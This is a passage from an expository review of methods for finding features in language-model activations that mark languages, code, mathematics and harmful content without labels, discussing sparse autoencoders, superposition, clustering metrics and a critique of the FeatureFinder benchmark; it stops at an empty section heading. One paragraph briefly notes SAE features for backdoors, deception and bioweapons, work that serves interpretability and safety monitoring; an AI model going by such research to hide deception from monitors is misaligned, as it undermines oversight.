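# Finding features that mark language, code, mathematics and harmful content in language-model activations without labels

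## Markers, activations and the places where labels enter

As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These lists differ between a French sentence, a Python script, an algebra problem and a request for help building a bomb. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, try to break activations down into features, each representing one property of the text. A feature that is active on one category of text and largely inactive on the others is a marker for that category.

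Someone with labelled text can find a marker for French fairly easily by comparing a model's activations on French and non-French sentences. Finding one without labels is harder but more useful, since a model may separate kinds of text that nobody thought to label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a search program called FeatureFinder and tested it on two questions that apply to every method in the field. The first is whether activations on, for example, French and German text differ in a way that an algorithm could detect without being told which is which. The second is whether the features the algorithm returns are sensible markers, which depends on what a marker has to show to count as sensible.

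### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are common words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks or even parts of a character. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, the Arabic letter ث takes up two tokens. Each token starts out as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the process in one line:

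$$x_i = h_i(x_{i-1}), \qquad 1 \le i \le L$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, $h_i$ is the computation in layer $i$, and $x_i$ is the activation after that layer. The model converts the last activation, $x_L$, into probabilities for the next token. Each activation belongs to one token at one layer. Many of the experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, numbered from 0.

Each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Because of attention, the same token, "table", can have different activations in a French and an English sentence. Both components add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe this stream as the bottleneck between earlier layers and all later ones,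 and note that any single component typically contributes only a small fraction of it. Researchers can read activations from the residual stream or from the output of either component, and a feature at one site may have no counterpart at another.

Activations belong to tokens, whereas "French" or "harmful" describes a whole passage, so every study needs a rule for getting from tokens to passages. FeatureFinder averages over the tokens of a prompt or uses the last few. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) scores a passage by its highest-scoring token. A feature that fires strongly once per page will score well under the maximum but poorly under the average.

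### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A single neuron, meaning one coordinate of the vector inside an MLP, is usually a poor marker, though it is the obvious place to look for one. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A Korean detector built on that neuron would also respond to the other three.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using tiny networks with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each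 feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Rarity matters because overlapping directions work well when few features are on at once and fail badly otherwise. In the pentagon, suppose each direction has length 1 and we read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If one feature is fully on, its own reading is 1, the readings of its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, are 0.31, and those of the two far features are −0.81. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes all four false readings. If instead the two features on either side of a third are fully on, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. High-dimensional spaces can fit far more features with little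 overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Languages are well suited to sharing a neuron, because a text is rarely in two of them at once. Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron whose activity best tracked Arabic script responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons mix features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and Bricken and colleagues later gave an example in which a neuron mixes features without superposition. Their example has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is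 ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Under either explanation the neuron is the wrong unit, and a search for markers has to consider directions that don't align with any single coordinate.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and produces a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers, one per dictionary entry. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

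$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a template. The encoder takes its dot product with the activation and adds a constant from $b_{\text{enc}}$ to get a raw score for one entry of $f(x)$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in the model's activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, to which only the nonzero entries contribute. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish what the SAE learns from the concepts the model may actually use. Most other work calls them features.

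Two versions of $\sigma$ are common. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold, which training adjusts, and zeroes whatever falls below it. Take four raw scores of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.4. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.1 and 2.4. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 keeps 0.9 as well, and on another token it might keep one score or none. Training a JumpReLU autoencoder means minimising

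$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero entries of $f(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. TopK fixes the count in advance, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) train on the reconstruction error alone in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

Neither formula contains a term for French, code or any other category. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, on general text like that used to train language models. They used four billion tokens for each dictionary of 16,384 features. But a low loss does not show that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure.

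Few features are active at a time. The SAEs in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) have 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20, or roughly one in a thousand, are active on an average token. The newer public dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) range from about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) report feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The feature is active on a token if entry 13788 of $f(x)$ is above zero for that token, and the size of the entry is its activation. The number is only a position in one dictionary, so feature 13788 at layer 11 is unrelated. Deng and colleagues ran text in ten languages through the model and found that the feature's mean activation was high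 on Chinese, which made it a candidate marker for Chinese.

### What counts as a marker

Consider an invented feature and 100 passages each of four kinds of text.

| Text | Mean activation | Passages on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| French | 4.2 | 84 of 100 |
| German | 0.1 | 3 of 100 |
| Python | 0.02 | 1 of 100 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0 of 100 |

The means alone make this feature a candidate marker for French. Its coverage, the share of French passages on which it fires, is 84%. Its specificity, the share of other passages on which it does not fire, is 296 out of 300, or about 99%. The table includes the last column because neither number can be calculated from the means. A mean of 4.2 could come from 84 passages at an activation of 5 or from 10 passages at 42, and in the second case the feature would miss nine in ten French passages.

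When a category is rare, a feature with 99% specificity can still fire mostly on other text. Suppose that 100 passages in a collection of 100,000 are French and that the feature fires on the rest as often as it does on the other rows of the table. It would fire on 84 French passages and about 1,330 others. Bricken and colleagues therefore measure specificity as the share of a feature's activity that falls on the right text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. Even if that feature fired on every Arabic token, its stray firings would be only about 0.03% of all tokens, so it is much more specific than the 81% suggests. The Arabic share also rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5.

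The results for coverage, which the paper calls "sensitivity", were less clear-cut. The Arabic feature does not fire on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. A dictionary can split one human category across several features, so that no single feature covers all of it.

The invented table also includes no Spanish or Italian, so a feature for Romance languages in general would look like a French feature. A feature that fires on "le" and "est" could produce much the same figures. A surface word, character or symbol that a feature responds to in this way is called a token cue. A marker that depends on a token cue may fail on French text without it and fire on English text that quotes it.

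A feature can be a good marker of French even if French activations don't group together. An activation is roughly a weighted sum of features, and two activations lie close to each other when they share the heavily weighted ones. In Rumbelow's example of colour words, a coarse grouping of activations might put the French and English words for one colour together and separate the languages only at a finer resolution. Evidence about whether activations group by language therefore doesn't settle whether a given marker is good.

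### Three steps at which labels can enter

Researchers call many of these searches unsupervised, but the procedures differ considerably. Rumbelow distinguishes between using labels to construct features and using them to select features when comparing methods on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, AxBench supplies 72 texts that contain it and 72 that do not, plus a separate test set with 36 of each. The only other step that can use labels is validation.

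When labels are used to construct a feature, they shape the feature itself. One such method needs labels to separate texts with the concept from texts without it, and takes the difference between the two groups' average activations as the feature's direction. On AxBench, this method has an average score of 0.946. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

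Labels at selection are used after the features exist, to decide which one to keep. One AxBench method tests all 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary on the labelled texts for a concept, keeps the one that separates them best, and scores 0.911 on the test set. A variant with no search uses the feature that the benchmark had already paired with each concept, and scores 0.755. Both use the same dictionary without retraining, so labels at selection seem to account for most of the gap between the variant and the fully supervised method. Some of the variant's shortfall may come from poor pairings, since the concepts are automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features and can be wrong. Rumbelow's method, exemplar partitioning, groups activations into regions instead of training an SAE, and reaches 0.937 under the same selection rule.

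Labels used for validation check a feature that has already been chosen, and they need to come from fresh text. If 16,384 meaningless features each fired on any passage with probability one half, about 16 of them would, by chance, fire on all five French passages in a sample and none of the five non-French ones. Labels can also validate a whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained theirs without labels, then used 61 labelled tasks, including language identification, to test whether it contained a feature that could do each task. That is a fair test of the dictionary, but anyone who then presented the best-scoring feature as a language marker would have used labels to select it.

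Deng and colleagues used language labels to find French features in a Gemma Scope dictionary, which had been built without them. They took a collection of the same sentences in ten languages, ran 100 items per language through the model, and ranked every feature by how much higher its mean activation was on French than on the other nine. They took the top-ranked features as the French ones. The sentences have the same meaning in every language, which helps to rule out topic as the explanation, but the ranking still requires knowing which sentences are French. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) included a separate validation step in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They chose language features on three labelled datasets and then tested them as a language detector on a fourth.

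FeatureFinder needs labels to find markers, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe it as recovering them without supervision. Its input is a set of prompts already sorted into groups, and its statistical test compares each feature's activations on one labelled group with those on the rest. A language model then screens the candidates for relevance to the group's category. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge the need for labels and leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work. An earlier step clusters the prompts by their activations alone and uses the language labels only to check how well the clusters match them.

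## Clustering prompts of known language

FeatureFinder's clustering step is the most direct test of whether activations separate languages by themselves. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on 10,000 generated prompts, 500 in each of 20 languages. They represented each prompt by its SAE feature activations from layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B.

### From activations to clusters

The lists need some preparation because a few activations are very large and most are zero. FeatureFinder first rescales each prompt's activations so that prompts don't look different just because some have more activity overall. It then takes logarithms to keep extreme features from dominating the rest. For example, log(1 + x), a common choice for data with many zeros, turns activations of 3 and 90 into about 1.4 and 4.5.

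FeatureFinder then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces thousands of features with a small set of new axes. The first axis is the direction along which the prompts differ most. Each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining difference, at right angles to those before it. FeatureFinder computes up to 200 axes and uses the first 50. These capture language only if it accounts for a good part of the differences between prompts.

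FeatureFinder links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours in the 50-dimensional space. The Leiden algorithm then divides this network into communities with more internal links than expected by chance. Users don't need to specify the number of communities, but they can make them larger or smaller with a resolution setting, which is 0.5 by default.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared this graph method with two standard ones. K-means places a fixed number of centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest. Agglomerative clustering starts with each prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the spread within clusters when combined. Both methods usually need a target number of clusters, and a researcher who chooses 20 because there are 20 languages is already using information from the labels.

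According to the paper's method section, the later search for markers does not use the clusters, but an appendix describes that search as running on them.

### Measuring agreement with the labels

The main measure, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), works on pairs of prompts. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share both a language and a cluster, $E$ the value of $A$ that chance would give, and $M$ the average of two counts: the pairs that share a language and the pairs that share a cluster. Then

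$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{M - E}$$

Suppose an algorithm sorts three French and three German prompts into two clusters. It puts all the French prompts and one German prompt in the first cluster, and the other two German prompts in the second. Six prompts make 15 pairs. Six pairs share a language, seven share a cluster and four share both, so $A = 4$. The number expected by chance is $E = 6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$, and $M = (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5$. The ARI is therefore 1.2 / 3.7, or 0.32, although only one of the six prompts is in the wrong cluster.

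Three related measures use entropy, the uncertainty about which group a prompt belongs to. For $n$ groups of equal size, entropy is $\ln n$. $H(L)$ is the entropy of the languages, $H(K)$ is the entropy of the clusters, and $I$ is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing a prompt's language reduces the uncertainty about its cluster, or the reverse.

$$\text{homogeneity} = \frac{I}{H(L)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{I}{H(K)}, \qquad \text{NMI} = \frac{2I}{H(L) + H(K)}$$

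Homogeneity is 1 when every cluster contains a single language, and completeness is 1 when all prompts in the same language are in the same cluster. The form of normalised mutual information (NMI) used here combines the two and equals the V-measure, another common score. In the example above, putting each of the six prompts in its own cluster would give a homogeneity of 1 but an ARI of 0.

Unlike ARI, these three measures don't correct for chance, which can inflate scores considerably. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) clustered languages by their average activations in multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Measured against the known language families, the clusters had a V-measure of 82.42 out of 100, but the random baseline scored 62.14.

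The silhouette score doesn't use the labels and measures how well separated the clusters are. Each prompt's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An average near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, while an average near 0 means prompts are typically about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

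### The benchmark and its ablation

| Method | ARI | NMI | Homogeneity | Completeness | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with Leiden | 0.315 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.525 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.078 |
| K-means | 0.118 | 0.278 | 0.264 | 0.293 | 0.112 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.042 |

The graph method is clearly better than the other two, and all three are well above chance. An ARI of 0.315 still falls short of recovering the languages. If the clusters were roughly equal in size, about 37% of prompt pairs in the same cluster would share a language, compared with 5% of random pairs, and about a third of same-language pairs would share a cluster.

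The silhouette of 0.005 means that the clusters are not separate clumps. They can still be useful, since a network of neighbours can follow a long, winding group with no clear centre. The measure also favours k-means, which looks for compact groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take the results as evidence that languages show up more in local neighbourhoods than in the overall layout of the activations, which seems a fair reading of the benchmark taken alone.

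In the same paper's ablation, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reran the clustering with 18 combinations of PCA size, neighbour count and resolution, using 17 languages with 200 prompts each, again at layer 0. ARI was only 0.016 to 0.031, about a tenth of the headline figure or less, and the number of clusters ranged from 185 to 396.

| | Main run | Ablation, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 20 | 17 |
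| Prompts per language | 500 | 200 |
| Clusters | not reported | 271 |
| ARI | 0.315 | 0.024 |
| NMI | 0.536 | 0.167 |
| Silhouette | 0.005 | 0.350 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the lower ARI to the smaller dataset and present the ablation only as a test of relative robustness. Dataset size alone seems unlikely to explain the lower score, because fewer languages should, if anything, make the task easier, and 200 prompts per language provide plenty of candidates for 15 neighbour links.

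The paper doesn't give the number of clusters in the main run, but its scores put a floor under it. Dividing homogeneity by completeness gives $H(K)/H(L)$. With 20 equally common languages, $H(L) = \ln 20 = 2.996$, so

$$H(K) = 2.996 \times \frac{0.548}{0.525} = 3.127 \approx \ln 22.8$$

The clusters in the main run therefore had the entropy of about 23 equal clusters. There could have been 271 clusters only if a couple of dozen held nearly all the prompts and the rest were tiny. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that they aligned clusters with the closest matching languages before evaluation. If they had merged all the clusters that matched one language, the labels would have helped form the groups being tested. But twenty merged groups could have had an entropy of at most 2.996, which is lower than the entropy in the main run, so they can't have scored the clusters that way.

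In the ablation, the large number of clusters explains part of the drop in ARI. If the 271 clusters were equal in size and each held only one language, the ARI would still be only about 0.10, because most same-language pairs would be split up. The actual ARI is 0.024, so the clusters must also mix languages. The NMI confirms this. The entropy of 271 clusters is at most $\ln 271 = 5.60$ and that of 17 languages is 2.83, so an NMI of 0.167 implies mutual information of at most 0.70 and homogeneity of at most 0.25, compared with a homogeneity of 0.548 in the main run.

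Even 0.25 may overstate the ablation's agreement with language. Randomly assigning 3,400 prompts to 271 equal clusters would give an average NMI of about 0.17, which is what the default settings achieved. The chance level would be lower for clusters of unequal size, and the ARI is positive, so some weak agreement with language probably remains. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suggest that NMI rises at higher resolutions because distinctions within languages emerge, but having more clusters would also raise it by chance.

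The main run's clusters partly match languages but are barely separated, while the ablation's are well separated but hardly match languages. The ablation's clusters average fewer than 13 prompts at the default settings, which is odd for a method that links every prompt to 15 others. Repeated or heavily templated prompts might produce such small, tight clusters, though this is a guess. Rerunning the default settings on 200 prompts per language drawn from the original 10,000 would show whether scale matters, but the paper reports no such run.

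The ablation is also a weak test of PCA. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare 50 components with 200 and find almost no difference. But FeatureFinder builds its graph from either 50 components or five fewer than the number computed, whichever is smaller, so the comparison is between 45 components and 50.

### What layer 0 can show

At layer 0, the model has applied attention only once, so the activations still depend heavily on the tokens themselves. Thai and Dutch text have almost no tokens in common, so an algorithm that groups their activations correctly may be detecting little more than the alphabet.

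The choice of languages makes this a serious possibility. Eight of the 20 (Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai) have a writing system that no other language in the set uses in the same way. The other 12 use the Latin alphabet. A program could use only the characters to give each of those eight languages its own cluster and put all the Latin-script prompts into a ninth. Its ARI on this benchmark would be 0.158, better than that of k-means or agglomerative clustering on the activations, and its NMI would be 0.669, better than that of the graph method.

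FeatureFinder's ARI is twice as high as this program's, so its clusters probably separate some of the Latin-script languages. But its homogeneity of 0.548 is only slightly above the program's 0.502, and it splits each language across several clusters, which the program would never do. A slightly better program could also count letters such as "ł", "ß" and "ã". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no clustering of the raw text, so their benchmark can't be used to measure how much the model's activations add to what the text already reveals.

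Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, included baselines of this kind in an earlier experiment on subject matter. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, EU law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged each model's last-layer activations over each sentence and grouped the averages with a Gaussian mixture model, which resembles k-means but lets a sentence belong partly to several clusters. They measured purity, the share of sentences that belong to the most common source in their cluster. Purity can't fall below 20% with five equally common sources, and it tends to rise with the number of clusters.

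With five clusters and PCA, the activations of BERT-base, an English model that processes the whole sentence at once, reached a purity of 87.7%. Averages of word2vec vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, reached 53.7%, and a topic model built from word counts reached 24.3%. BERT's activations therefore contained much more information about the source than the individual words did. For GPT-2, which like Gemma uses only the preceding text, purity was 70.3% with PCA but 37.8% without it, below word2vec, so a poor clustering score may come from the preprocessing rather than a lack of information in the activations.

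Aharoni and Goldberg also looked at the sentences that ended up in the wrong cluster. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, and 340 of those contained numbers. The subtitles cluster included 372, and 61% of those contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40% of sentences overall. These token cues pulled sentences into the wrong cluster. Other errors, such as the subtitle "Oxygen supply at 50%" in the medical cluster, are arguably not errors, because the labels record where a sentence came from, which isn't always what it is about.

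### Languages in deeper layers

Earlier work on multilingual encoders suggests that languages group differently at different depths. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, ran k-means on mBERT's vectors for random words from TED talks, with the number of clusters set to the number of languages. The V-measure was 35.5% for the embeddings, which represent words without context, and 80.5% for the last layer. In plots of the embeddings, the Romance languages were close together, as were mainland and Taiwanese Chinese, but in the last layer they were separate. Gonen and colleagues then used language labels to find the part of the space that best predicts language, and clustered the vectors within it. The scores rose to 61.8% and 90.4%. K-means on the original embeddings had evidently missed much of the language information they contained, and labels were needed to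 identify the relevant directions.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied 88 languages in another encoder, XLM-R, using labels to find the axes that best separate them. Along these axes, languages appeared to group by script in the early layers and the last one, and loosely by family in the middle layers. They also found that, in the middle layers, the activations of different languages are arranged similarly around different averages. When they moved activations from one language's average to another's and restricted them to the second language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%.

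An offset of this sort helps a clustering algorithm because it moves all the text in a language the same way. Libovický and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's language from mBERT's averaged activations with 91.9% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 28.5% after they subtracted each language's average. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) offers a plausible reason: function words, such as "the" and "of", are frequent in any text in a language and so contribute strongly to its average, while the varying content of the sentences cancels out. If so, even a language offset in a deep layer may depend a good deal on particular words.

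Recent work on Llama models has produced conflicting accounts of where language shows up. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) took 400,000 European Parliament sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the average activation for each language in Llama 3.2 1B. At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 99% of sentences were closest to the average of their own language, although the groups overlapped more at layer 8. Neither topic nor script can explain the result, because the three versions of each sentence have the same meaning and the three languages share an alphabet.

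*CLaS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, places language-specific information mainly in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B, where the average vectors for different languages point in increasingly different directions. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), two-dimensional plots of two small models show languages forming clusters near the input and output and blending in the middle.

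Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Martins and Dunn used labels to compute the averages, so they could detect a consistent difference between languages even if other differences were larger. A two-dimensional plot shows only the most prominent structure. FeatureFinder's clustering is more like the plot, because it has no labels to pick out the differences between languages. Even if a test that uses labels can identify the language of 99% of sentences at a given layer, clustering at that layer could still give poor results if topic or style accounts for more of the variation.

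Martins and Dunn also tested 70 strings that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers these strings lay between the two languages. They were nearer to Portuguese in the first layers and moved towards Spanish from layer 4. A clustering algorithm would have to assign each of these strings to a cluster, although either language would be correct.

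Pairs of related languages with different scripts can help separate the effect of language from that of alphabet. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports clustering 19 language vectors, computed with labels from translations of the same texts at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. The closest pair was Hindi and Urdu, at a cosine distance of 0.024. Their everyday spoken forms are very similar, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one, so a shared alphabet can't explain why their vectors are close. Other groups are harder to explain, including one of Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese. Random vectors produced no comparable structure. FeatureFinder's 20 languages include no pair like Hindi and Urdu, and the benchmark covers only layer 0. The warning in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) that apparent language structure may partly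 reflect script, tokenization or domain therefore applies especially to this benchmark.

### Clustering documents without a target

In all of these tests, the researchers had chosen the categories beforehand. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also clustered ordinary collections of text to see what groups would emerge. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of the 65,536 features in a layer-50 SAE fired on at least one token. They ignored how strongly each feature fired and defined the similarity of two documents as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If one document activates 300 features, another activates 200 and they share 100, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. They then used spectral clustering to group the documents by similarity.

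Clustering real chatbot prompts into 50 groups produced clusters that a language model described as "'What is' questions in German", "Requests to write a poem in German", "Questions and requests in Russian and Polish" and "Writing Python scripts for specific tasks". Clustering a collection of web pages, code and papers produced groups for programming test files and for advanced mathematical problems and proofs. Clustering by SAE features can thus pick out language, code and mathematics without labels. But German prompts are split across at least two clusters by what the user wanted, and Russian shares a cluster with Polish. Such a grouping is reasonable, yet it would have a low ARI when scored against language labels.

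Some of these clusters are also loose. Jiang and colleagues had a language model assign each document to a cluster using only the clusters' descriptions. The model chose the original cluster for 24% of the German "What is" questions, 53% of the Python scripts, and 94% of the mathematical problems and proofs. A low percentage may result from a poor description as well as a poor cluster. Across whole datasets, the SAE clusters did about as well on this test as clusters from a conventional text-embedding model.

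Jiang and colleagues controlled which differences between texts mattered by keeping only the features whose descriptions resembled chosen key phrases. They tested this on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. The filtered features could separate the paragraphs by each of these four properties, whereas conventional embeddings tended to group them by topic. The filter needs no labelled documents, but someone must name the category first, which amounts to supervising the selection of features.

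The same approach failed on real tweets labeled for sentiment and emotion, where Jiang and colleagues found no combination of key phrases and number of features that worked well. They suggest that a dictionary may contain many more features for sadness than for surprise, in which case the algorithm will separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. The same could happen with languages, because distances between SAE activations depend on how finely the dictionary divides each category. A dictionary with hundreds of features for English and a handful for Thai could split English into many clusters and leave Thai in one, even if the model distinguishes the two languages well.

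## Catalogues of features built without labels

Most clustering experiments on languages start with text in categories that the researchers have already chosen. Another method starts with general text and builds a catalogue of whatever features an algorithm can separate in the model's activations. Researchers then look for the entries that respond to French, Python or algebra. They don't have to guess the categories in advance, but a catalogue can contain millions of entries, and they still have to work out which ones are markers.

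### Sparse autoencoder dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues built an early catalogue of this kind from a one-layer language model with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Besides the Arabic feature, they found features for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

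Features like these are easy to check because a short program can recognise Arabic letters or a DNA sequence. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether they depend on more than a token cue. A Hebrew feature might respond to the language or only to the alphabet, and one way to find out would be to test it on Yiddish, which uses the same alphabet.

The categories also depend on the size of the dictionary. The 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One of these responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Few people would have thought to label that last category, which is a good reason to build the catalogue before choosing labels.

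Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In a sample of ten million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the catalogue could be missing a category represented mainly in the remainder.

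The dictionaries included features for type signatures in code, security vulnerabilities, backdoors, deception and dangerous content such as bioweapons. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to it in images. Features for security vulnerabilities could be active both on vulnerable code and on prose about vulnerabilities. Such a feature marks the subject of security reasonably well but marks code poorly, since it would miss most programs and fire on some English. A bioweapons feature might likewise respond to a history of arms control as well as to a request for instructions. Templeton and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such features.

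Abstract features need a different test of specificity, since no list of characters defines them. Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the surrounding text matched a proposed description of the feature. They did this for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Strong activations nearly always matched the description, while weak ones occurred in text about related subjects, such as other San Francisco landmarks. But the researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret. They found coverage harder to measure, because it requires finding text that the feature should respond to but doesn't.

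Public dictionaries now cover whole families of models. In Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs for three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Three of the additions could help in a search for markers:

- The chat models have their own SAEs, which the team fine-tuned on the models' answers to user prompts. Such text is probably closer to the requests that a harmful-content marker has to deal with than general training text is.
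- Training penalises features that fire very often, and a feature that fires on most text can't mark a category.
- Some dictionaries cover four layers at once, which may help with features that are spread over several layers.

The Gemma Scope 2 release comes with a demo by McDougall and colleagues on safety-relevant features. But the Google DeepMind team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

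*Qwen-Scope* (2026) does something similar for seven models in Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer. The examples include feature 6159, for Chinese, and feature 36398, for classical Chinese. The classical Chinese feature is the more interesting marker because classical and modern Chinese share most of their characters, so the script alone can't explain why it fires. However, the case studies give no figures for how often either feature fires on other text.

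The Qwen team found feature 6159, a Chinese-language feature, after a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked features by their activation on that answer, and this one stood out. The method needed a single example rather than a labelled dataset, but someone still had to notice that the answer contained Chinese, so choosing the example involved a kind of labelling.

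*Qwen-Scope* describes two more systematic ways to search a dictionary. One is the contrastive method that Deng and colleagues used to find French features, which uses labels to select features. The other is automatic interpretation, in which a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. This doesn't require text sorted by category, but the descriptions depend on the distinctions the describing model draws, and someone looking for Chinese features still has to search the descriptions for "Chinese".

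Feature descriptions may not hold for text unlike the passages they were written from. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests the public descriptions for Gemma Scope 2 across languages, scripts and rewordings. The study also compares reading the features at the last token with averaging them over the text. The conditions came out in the same order either way, but only the last-token readings separated them cleanly from their baselines. A useful feature in any dictionary could therefore look mediocre if researchers read it in the wrong place.

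### A region of code and mathematics features

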